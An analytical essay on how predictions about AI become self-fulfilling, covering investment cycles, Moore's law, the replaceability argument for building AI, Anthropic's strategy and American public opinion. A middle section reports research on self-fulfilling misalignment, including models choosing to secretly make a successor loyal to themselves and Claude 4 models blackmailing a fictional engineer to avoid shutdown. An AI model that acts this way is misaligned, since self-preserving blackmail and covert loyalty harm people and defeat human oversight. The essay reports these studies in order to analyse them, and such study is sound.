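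A forecast conditional on governments limiting AI can be misread, because governments are more likely to limit AI after it has frightened them, so a limit might be a sign that advanced AI is already close. The forecaster should say whether the 20% describes what a limit would achieve if governments chose one today, or what usually follows once they are scared enough to act. Alexander reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional questions among those researchers still have to test them on.

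The line about METR commits the forecaster in advance. Without it, a believer in rapid progress could dismiss a low estimate as a temporary lull, and a sceptic could dismiss a high one as company publicity.

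## How predictions about AI help make themselves true

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true partly because people believed it and acted on it. For example, a forecast that AI will replace a company's researchers by 2028 can lead investors to put more money into AI, which may make this happen sooner.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) explained the idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* with an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but like any bank it doesn't keep enough cash to repay all its depositors at once. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent. A few people withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others into joining it, and the bank fails within two days. Everyone who believed the rumour can now point to the failure as proof.

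Merton also wrote about two countries that believe war between them is "inevitable". Each builds up its weapons in defence, the other takes this as a threat, and the preparations help to bring the war about. Governments that believe they are in a race for AI could behave the same way, each speeding up because it expects the others to.

Merton required the belief to be false at first. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Biggs (2011) instead asks whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome, which is an easier test to apply. For AI, this means asking whether an outcome would have happened if few people had believed in it. Biggs adds that the people involved must misunderstand what happened. British drivers keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so Biggs doesn't count it as a self-fulfilling prophecy.

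Biggs reviews statistical studies of American bank panics, including the one in Chicago in 1932, and finds little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks, as a run does in Merton's example. A run could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals temporarily, but most of the banks that failed permanently were already weaker before the panic. Large depositors knew which banks were sound and tended to leave their money in them.

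Beliefs have clearer effects elsewhere. In experiments that Biggs cites, people who were given a dummy painkiller and told it worked reported 0.85 standard deviations less pain than people who received nothing. In ordinary drug trials, where patients know they may be getting a dummy, the difference was only 0.27. In another experiment, researchers reversed the popularity rankings on a music website. The least popular songs gained downloads because users thought they were hits, but the very best songs gradually climbed back up the rankings.

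### From promise to requirement

Depositors can ruin a bank in an afternoon, but a new technology takes years of work. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how promises keep people working on it. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, point out that promises matter most before there is a product to sell, when investors have to keep paying for something nobody has shown to be useful.

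*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) quotes Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who described in 1998 how a technical option becomes a promise, then "a requirement to be achieved", and finally a necessity that others must support. For example, a laboratory might suggest that it could double a car battery's capacity, and so win a grant and a partnership with a carmaker. The carmaker designs a new model around the battery and tells its shareholders when the car will go on sale. The laboratory now has a deadline, and if it gives up, the carmaker loses a factory and several people lose their jobs.

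Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, describe expectations as "generative" because they guide what people do and attract investment. They also argue that expectations can become hard to reverse once people have built things that depend on them. But a requirement such as a carmaker's deadline only makes people try harder and for longer. It can't change a battery's chemistry, so they may still fail.

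### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue for another ten years, taking the number from about 64 to about 65,000. In 1975 he revised his prediction to a doubling every two years.

Chip companies came to treat this forecast as a timetable. Each expected to lose customers to rivals that kept up if its own next chip fell behind. From the early 1990s, American chip companies jointly published roadmaps of the lenses, chemicals and machines they would need each year, and an international version followed later that decade. Suppliers could therefore start developing a machine years before anyone ordered it.

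The forecast held up remarkably well. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Fifty years of doubling every two years would give

2,300 × 2²⁵ ≈ 77 billion

transistors by 2021. Apple sold a laptop chip that year with 57 billion.

Chips would surely have improved even if nobody had heard of Moore's law, because smaller transistors were cheaper and faster. But progress would probably have been less regular, since each supplier would have had to guess when its customers would be ready. So belief in the law explains the steady pace better than it explains why chips improved at all. Engineers also knew that they were keeping the law true by working to its schedule. That makes Moore's law more like the convention of driving on the left than like the run on Merton's bank, where depositors didn't realize that they were causing the failure they feared.

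Intel also made a forecast that belief could not make true. It expected the design behind its Pentium 4 processor, launched in 2000, to reach about 10 gigahertz. The company had a strong incentive to meet this target and plenty of money to spend on it, but the chips ran too hot, and Intel never sold a Pentium 4 faster than 3.8 gigahertz.

### Money, computing capacity and better models

Promises about AI could make themselves true in a similar way:

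1. Forecasters and company leaders predict that more computing power will produce much better AI.
2. Investors and large technology companies pay for data centres.
3. Developers use them to train larger models and run more experiments.
4. The new models are better, so the original forecast looks more credible.
5. Forecasters become more confident, and companies spend more.

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, by Bloomberg's count. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is not a forecast of next year's AI spending. The leases show how a promise becomes a requirement, because a company that has rented a data centre until the 2050s has to find something profitable to run in it and will be reluctant to conclude that AI has stopped improving.

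A forecast can lead companies to invest even if they think it is unlikely to come true. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance of advanced AI within five years. If advanced AI arrives and the company has no data centres, it loses $500 billion. If it builds them and advanced AI doesn't arrive, it wastes $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 billion (0.2 × $500 billion) if it stays out and $80 billion (0.8 × $100 billion) if it builds, so it builds. Biggs explains bank runs in much the same way, since a depositor loses little by withdrawing money from a sound bank and could lose everything by leaving it in a failing one.

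This spending could bring advanced AI forward by many years. In an invented example, advanced AI needs a training run about 1,000 times as large as today's, or ten doublings, and the cost of computing halves every two years. If developers kept their budgets constant, they would need 20 years. If they doubled their budgets every year, their computing power would double three times every two years, and they would need just under seven years. Investors' belief would then bring advanced AI forward by about 13 years, but advanced AI would arrive even without that belief.

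The sequence doesn't prove that forecasts caused the spending. By July 2026 customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of $100 billion a year, and a company that sees such demand has a good reason to build data centres whatever anyone predicts about superintelligence. Forecasts probably mattered more in the years before there was much revenue, as Brown and Michael would expect.

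Heavy spending does not guarantee the promised result. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid huge amounts of fibre-optic cable because many people believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. It was actually doubling roughly every year. Much of the cable lay unused, and in 2002 Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt. Other companies later bought the cable cheaply and used it, so the investors did help to build the internet they had predicted, though many of them lost their money.

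Some critics compare the AI boom to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Biggs cites the original, run by Charles Ponzi in 1920, as proof that belief alone can sustain high returns for a while. The sums invested quadrupled every month until Ponzi came under investigation and a newspaper reported that he had previously been arrested for fraud. Unlike Ponzi, AI companies have a product that people use. The comparison is partly apt when a chip supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's chips, because some of the supplier's sales then depend on its own belief in AI.

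### Three accounts of promises about AI

Several scholars argue that talk about AI helps bring about the future it describes. Bareis and Katzenbach make this argument about governments. They read 14 documents published between July 2017 and June 2021, including strategies, a presidential speech and a web page, and found that China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. All four governments also said that AI had to be adopted, described its effects as uncertain and called for national leadership. They thus promised to steer a technology that they described as something that would happen to them.

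Their larger claim is that these strategies could lock countries into a particular path, because governments back the words with money and rules. This is plausible, but Bareis and Katzenbach studied the wording of the strategies and did not track spending. In their summary, they write that the strategies have a lock-in function, but in the article itself they write more cautiously that lock-in "might" follow. They also note that governments revise or drop their strategies, and that American policy on AI changed substantially after the 2016 election. To show an effect, someone would have to compare governments' spending before and after they published a strategy with the spending of similar governments that did not publish one.

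*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* is about investors and company leaders. Ordinary hype concerns a product that people can soon try, so it tends to collapse if the product disappoints. "Deep hype" is the promise that a technology will transform civilization at some distant, undefined time. Such a promise is almost impossible to check, so it can attract money for much longer. A company that promises a new kind of insulin will fail if the insulin doesn't work, but a company that promises general intelligence can change what it means by the term.

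The article is theoretical. It interprets a selection of statements and documents from AGI's promoters, and sorts the uncertainties they raise into two groups. One group concerns AGI itself, such as what it is and when it will arrive, and the other concerns its possible effects, such as those on the economy and on ethics. The article describes one way hype could attract investment, but does not test whether investors put in more money because of it. A researcher could test this by interviewing investors, or by comparing the funding of companies that promised AGI with that of similar companies that promised only better software.

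The claim that nobody can check promises about AGI is also out of date. Many forecasts now come with dates and measures, and people have graded them. *AI 2027*, for example, was graded by its own forecasters. The criticism still applies to the vaguest promises, such as universal abundance.

Barkett asks how company leaders gain the authority to describe the future for everyone else. The evidence is a close comparison of Altman's "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", which Barkett finds share four habits:

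- Each writer distances himself from hype or admits that the story has a darker side, then makes sweeping predictions anyway.
- Each presents advanced AI as the next stage of a journey that humanity had already begun.
- Each admits to risks without making the predictions any narrower.
- Each describes a future that seems to need companies like his own, while barely mentioning that they are businesses.

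Barkett argues that rivals have good reason to sound different, so these similarities probably come from the position both companies are in. But Amodei's essay came out a few weeks after Altman's, and Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may be part of the explanation. With only two essays, it is hard to tell how large a part they play. It would help to know whether the heads of drug companies or small AI firms write the same way.

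It is also unclear how much authority such essays create. Altman testified to a US Senate committee in May 2023 because his company had made ChatGPT. He published "The Intelligence Age" more than a year later, and senators would very likely have listened to him even if he had never written an essay. Barkett shows how the leaders present their authority, but people may accept it mostly because of the products and money behind it.

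### Stories as training data

Stories about AI may also influence AI directly. Developers first train a language model to predict text from a vast collection of books, articles and web pages, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to act as a helpful assistant and to solve problems. If much of the pretraining text describes AI systems that deceive people and seize power, the model might come to treat this as how an AI behaves. Researchers call the result self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people who build or use a system.

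This can happen even if no investor or minister believes the prediction. A novelist who thinks robot uprisings are nonsense could still add to the training text that makes one more likely. This stretches Merton's idea a good deal, but it makes the test much easier to apply, because researchers can train the same model with and without the stories.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.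 The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any assistant training. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions, but not those in the second.

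| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a far larger effect than bad ones. The documents about badly behaved AI raised misaligned choices by 6 percentage points on familiar scenarios and made no difference on the others. Filtering helped more, but the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as frightening stories, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the frightening stories.

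After assistant training, when the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained with good examples did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra stories of bad AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to remove. If so, frightening stories about AI could help prevent what they describe.

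These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer may not act on it. The researchers trained each version only once, because pretraining is expensive, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

A test on a larger model gave weaker results. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three copies of a model the size of o4-mini. OpenAI gave one copy about 230,000 of the same good documents, another the same number of bad ones, and the third neither. It then trained all three in mathematical and other reasoning. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In realistic conversations, the copy given good documents and the copy given bad ones behaved about equally well, and both behaved slightly better than the third. When the models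 worked as agents, they showed no significant difference on average.

OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, which it added only after pretraining. A company that included good examples from the start might get better results. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that what works on a small model's multiple-choice answers will also work on an agent.

In tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this happened mainly because the models' safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and hadn't prepared them to act on their own, so they fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI. Training an experimental model on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AIs cut its blackmail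 rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported the finding with more certainty than the researchers had. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the models "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but that doesn't prove bad stories caused it. The researchers did not train a model without science fiction to see whether it would still attempt blackmail.

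Stories can affect a model even if they aren't about AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

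In other experiments for the same paper, the model picked up habits more readily from helpful characters than from dismissive ones. This suggests that developers who remove every evil robot from the training text could still leave in the stories that influence the model most, because a kind doctor who takes revenge on a rude patient may resemble an AI assistant more than the Terminator does. But the extra training consisted entirely of these stories, so they had far more influence than a few novels would have in a vast collection of text.

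Writers have wondered whether they should stop publishing warnings about AI. In June 2025, AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* answered that training after pretraining matters much more, that one more story is "a drop in the ocean", and that developers could filter out harmful text if it turned out to be a problem. The group has an interest in this answer, since it had just published *AI 2027*, but results from Tice and colleagues support its second point. They added about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of bad examples in pretraining, equivalent to some 38,000 novels of roughly 130,000 tokens each, and this raised misaligned choices by 6 points. A single writer can safely ignore the effect, but a developer has much more reason to care because it can choose text on that scale.

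### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Merton also mentioned the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, the "suicidal prophecy", which people make false by acting on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. Governments believed them and agreed to phase out the gases from 1987, which prevented the worst of the damage. In a later NASA simulation of a world without the agreement, about two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

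When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warnings may have helped prevent it, or they may have been exaggerated. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing software that stored years as two digits. Little went wrong on 1 January, even in Italy, which had started late and spent much less than the United States. The repairs certainly prevented some failures, but the comparison suggests that the most alarming warnings were exaggerated. If the next few years pass without an AI catastrophe, people will argue about the AI warnings in the same way, and to settle the argument they will need a similar comparison with a place that did less to prepare.

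A warning can also speed up the thing it warns against. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who has spent decades warning about superintelligence, had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find early funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the effect is plausible, because persuading people that a technology could end the world also persuades them that it is powerful.

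The table asks of several predictions what would have happened, or would happen, if few people had believed them.

| Prediction | Likely outcome if few people believed it |
|---|---|
| Halley's comet will return | It returns on the same date |
| Merton's sound bank will fail | It survives |
| The number of transistors on a chip will double every two years | Chips improve, but less regularly |
| Chlorofluorocarbons will destroy most of the ozone layer | They do |
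| Someone will build advanced AI eventually | Someone probably does, as computing becomes cheaper |
| Someone will build advanced AI by 2030 | Much less likely, because companies build fewer data centres |

The entries on AI are judgements, because nobody can rerun history with more sceptical investors. A chart of investor confidence and model performance would also look much the same whichever had the larger effect on the other, because investors become more confident when models improve, and models improve partly because investors fund them.

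Economists could learn more from a change in AI spending whose cause had nothing to do with AI, such as a rise in interest rates that forced companies to cancel data centres. If progress slowed a year or two later, much of the earlier progress must have depended on investors' confidence. If progress hardly slowed, most of it would have happened without the forecasts.

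## Inevitability, responsibility and consent

If progress in AI depends partly on what people decide to fund and build, those people bear some responsibility for it. Many developers reply that someone else would build advanced AI if they didn't. This replaceability argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not I do.
2. Nobody is responsible for something that would have happened anyway.
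3. So I do nothing wrong by building it.
4. If I would build it more safely than whoever took my place, building it is even the right thing to do.

The opening premise is much easier to defend if it means "eventually" than if it means "soon". But if people can be responsible for things that would have happened without them, the argument fails even if the premise is true.

Suppose three dinner guests each secretly put a lethal dose of poison in their host's wine, unaware that the others are doing the same. The host dies, and each guest can truthfully say that the host would have died without their poison. If that excused one guest, it would excuse all three, and nobody would be responsible for the murder. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded in 1984 that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

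Courts have reached similar conclusions. In a 1927 Wisconsin case, a fire started by a railway joined another fire and burned a man's timber, which either fire alone would have destroyed. The court made the railway pay for all the damage, although it was willing to suppose that the railway might have escaped liability if the other fire had been natural or much larger. In AI development, the other fire corresponds to rival companies, whose managers may be making the same excuse. People who describe AI as a tide or a runaway train treat those companies' actions as a natural force.

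Developers can fairly object that they aren't trying to poison anyone. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) described a closer case. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener chemist will take it and advance the research faster. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because people are especially responsible for what they themselves do. Many readers think he should take the job and work slowly. But if George works harder than his rival would have and trains ten more chemists, he can no longer say that he took the job to hold the research back.

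A developer's claims that "it will happen anyway" and "I would do it more safely" can both be true if the developer makes no difference to whether advanced AI arrives but does affect how safe it is. However, a developer who takes credit for making AI safer should also accept blame for anything else their involvement changes, such as how soon advanced AI arrives.

Even when an event is certain, its timing matters morally. Everyone dies eventually, but that is no defence to murder. If a company brings advanced AI forward by a year, researchers have a year less to learn how to control it and accountants have a year less to find other work, although some patients may get a cure in time. The company also influences the terms on which AI arrives, including who owns it, who may inspect it and what it will refuse to do.

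### What one developer can change

In a simple model, whoever builds advanced AI first determines what happens. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if a careless company is first and 10% if a careful one is. If a careful company joins the race and has a 30% chance of winning, the overall risk is

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%.

The table shows how the result changes if the careful company also affects its rivals. All the numbers are invented.

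| What happens | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| The careful company stays out | 20% |
| It joins and affects nobody else | 17% |
| It joins, and the extra competition raises every developer's risk by a quarter | 21% |
| It joins, and rivals copy its precautions, cutting their risk to 15% | 13.5% |
| It joins, and all developers slow down together, halving every risk | 8.5% |

Joining reduces the risk by 3 percentage points if the company affects nobody else, but that benefit disappears if the extra competition raises everyone's risk by more than about 18%. The largest reduction comes from a general slowdown. No company can bring that about alone, and a developer who asks only "What if I stopped?" won't consider it.

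### Anthropic's reasons for building

Anthropic has defended its choice to build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to "authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he added that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, so people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to. He believes a careful company can make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company didn't exist.

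Amodei describes a mechanism called the "race to the top". When Anthropic hires someone who chose it because of a safety practice, he asks the new employee to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Outsiders could test this by checking whether rivals adopt a practice soon after losing recruits over it.

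Amodei also admits a tension in this strategy. A leading company can pull its rivals upwards more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In the table, the first effect lowers the risk to 13.5% and the second raises it to 21%. A real company could have both effects, and nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Only "infeasible" is an inevitability claim. "Undesirable" implies that he would want to build AI even if the whole world could stop, so his case doesn't rest entirely on replaceability. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. The replaceability argument implies that it should continue even then, as long as it was slightly safer than its rivals. He evidently thinks there are things a company shouldn't do even if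 others will.

Anthropic comes closest to a pure replaceability argument in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Zvi's blog, quotes Anthropic's warning that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Zvi calls this an excuse for withdrawing an earlier commitment not to release potentially unsafe models. The warning may well be true, but it concerns one developer pausing alone.

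Anthropic has also made proposals for developers as a group. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that in June it called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Amodei's September plan separates what different groups can do:

- One company can give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Companies in democratic countries can agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, though some of this needs government support.
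- Democratic governments can try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if they can find ways to verify compliance.

In November he also proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people. The company's position is therefore roughly that it will slow down a lot if others have to as well. Such a promise means much more if the company works hard to bring that condition about.

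Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you would do it more safely than your competitors (*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res, 2026). But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater one to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". This seems right, and outsiders can check whether a developer is doing so by looking at what it tells legislators and the public, as well as at how it trains its models.

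There is some reason to think circumstances could change. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that both Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. If each executive would like to slow down but assumes the others won't, their prediction of a race is partly self-fulfilling.

### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control but is racing "to build it first". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

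Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories to the statement by 24 November, including Soares, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who disagree this much about AI can hardly agree on what Anthropic should do instead, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of support for any particular policy.

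Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three charges that the center made when it announced the statement:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy by dropping its commitments to pause even if others didn't.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The charge about investors shows that Anthropic expects to profit from something it calls dangerous, which is uncomfortable but publicly known. The charge about pausing can't settle the dispute, because if pausing alone would make the world less safe, Anthropic was right to drop the commitment. The lobbying charge would be the most damaging if true. Laws bind every developer, so a company that weakens them can't use less careful rivals as an excuse.

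The evidence on lobbying is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic has long advocated regulation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds that a leaked bill the company drafted was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act. He thinks the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

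Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, told the press that the signatories all fear a company that has come to believe its own power is good for everyone, as Constantin reports. Any developer can believe it is the careful one. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's founders worried about Google's lead in AI, and that Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Each group may have been right about the company it distrusted, but each added a competitor to the race.

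Anthropic's defenders reply that abstaining would leave the field to less careful companies. This is a persuasive argument against closing now, because most of Anthropic's more than 5,000 employees would probably find jobs at other AI companies, and OpenAI and Google would carry on with one fewer rival pressing them on safety. It is less persuasive as a defence of everything Anthropic has done since 2021, because a company can do many things short of closing, such as staying slightly behind the most advanced models. Amodei accepts in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

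Mowshowitz observes that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. In the table, a 17% chance of disaster is better than 20%, but few people would board an aircraft that had either chance of crashing.

### Who readers blame when AI does harm

The sentence "AI is coming for your job" has AI as its subject and mentions no employer. If such wording leads people to blame the technology, it could protect the companies that build and use it. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes a small test of this idea with students at the University of South Carolina.

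The students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model made by a company called Health A.I. After it recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, several patients went to hospital and one died. One version of the story described the AI as an agent that "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while the other described it more like an instrument, with a recommendation that "was generated by" it. Students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were. The researchers recruited 157 students and kept the 122 who finished and remembered the story.

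| Average responsibility | AI as agent | AI as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 72 | 69 |
| AI | 50 | 49 |
| Patients | 43 | 42 |

The wording made almost no difference to the averages. The researchers found effects only in a statistical model that included students' experience with AI. In that model, students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the text described it as an agent (*p* = 0.032). The researchers also concluded that readers of the agent version held the company less responsible, but in the plain averages those readers held it slightly more responsible. Because the study had 122 students and several models were possible, both findings need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

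The two texts also differ in more than grammar, since only the agent version calls the recommendation an error. Both mention that families are preparing a lawsuit against Health A.I., which may have led students to blame the company whichever text they read. Hou and colleagues likewise found, in a much larger sample, that human-like wording hardly changed how people ranked developers, users and AI by responsibility.

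The average ratings for the company, the AI and the patients add up to about 162, so the students did not treat responsibility as a fixed 100 points to share out. They could blame the AI without excusing the company. Developers who make the replaceability argument by pointing to all the other companies building AI seem to assume the opposite, that each additional culprit reduces their own blame.

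Companies have also tried to shift legal blame to their software. In 2024 Air Canada denied responsibility for advice its website chatbot had given a passenger about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected that idea and ordered the airline to pay.

### From "whether" to "how to adapt"

A head teacher who asks parents "How should our school adapt to AI tutors?" has already decided that there will be AI tutors. Parents can suggest longer or shorter lessons, but anyone who wants no AI tutors has to challenge the question first and may look unhelpful. Calling a transition inevitable has the same effect on a larger scale, because people then discuss only how to live with it and skip the decision about whether to have it.

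Sometimes that is the right discussion. If a dam has burst, people downstream should talk about evacuation. But a decision that one group can't make may still be open to another. A hospital can't determine whether anyone builds advanced AI, though it can decide whether to buy a diagnostic system. School principals have more power than most people to make sure that children write, yet Westervelt (2026), in *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"*, reports that her children's principal called it "inevitable" that humans would stop writing.

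Consent requires a real chance to refuse. A patient whose surgeons will operate whatever she says has not consented, even if they let her choose the day. The standard has to be looser for a whole society, since no technology could go ahead if every citizen had a veto. A reasonable test is whether people could have refused through a vote, a law or a regulator, and whether they knew roughly what they were accepting.

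Nolan reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can decline to buy the shares after reading this, but people who never buy a share or use a chatbot face the same risk and have no equivalent choice.

In September Amodei wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slowing down would allow more time for public debate. The phrase covers how AI is used but not whether anyone builds it. He also wants legislation, though, and elected politicians could make it much stricter than he would like.

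Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's plan leaves the industry to regulate itself and that all its proposals benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors because governments require them and can impose large fines. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the employees at the next desk may also end up applying for a job there. These are good reasons to put the evaluators under a public authority, but weaker reasons to do without them until one exists.

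### What Americans want done

Many Americans expect AI to develop differently from how they think it should. In a survey of 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 67% expected someone to develop superhuman AI, according to the polling firm's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop it, either ever or until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute is not neutral, since it wants strict limits on advanced AI and organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments.

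Since 67% and 64% add up to 131%, at least 31% of people must both expect superhuman AI and not want it on present terms. People who knew more about what AI can do were more likely to expect it and more likely to call its risks good reasons not to develop it. So even if some rationalization takes place, many people still expect advanced AI without accepting it.

In the same survey, 73% of respondents supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. Only 5% wanted companies to develop AI as quickly as possible. Respondents favoured international scientific organizations and national regulators to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI; technology companies came fourth.

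These figures probably overstate how settled opinion is. Before answering, people read that many AI researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, an alarming prospect. They also approved of policies that conflict. Regulation "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before release, was among the three most popular approaches, but so was regulation "like software", which companies can usually release without permission. The institute's summary mentions only the comparison with pharmaceuticals. Bryson Gillette's rankings put regulation like software ahead of the pause, so more than a third of people must have supported both kinds of regulation.

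A poll without this sponsor points in the same direction. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov survey from May 2026 in which 71% of respondents, and 79% of those aged 65 and over, said that AI development was moving too fast. The survey also found that 64% thought AI was unlikely to produce economic gains that benefit everyone. However, someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still want advanced AI in twenty years.

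In November 2026, voters had a more direct choice on 41 local measures in ten states that would restrict the building of data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that 77% of all voters rejected data centres.

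These votes were binding decisions about whether to build something, so they are stronger evidence than poll answers. But people were voting on buildings near their homes more than on superintelligence. Mahoney describes anger about utility bills and pollution, and *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about land use and local control. In Texas, where data centres featured in many campaigns, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) quotes an organizer who said rural voters resented officials closing schools while "giving billions to data centers". Someone who uses ChatGPT every day could vote against a data centre for any of these reasons.

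The towns weren't typical either. Citizens' petitions started more than half of the measures, which means many of them came from towns that already had organized opposition. A national vote might be closer.

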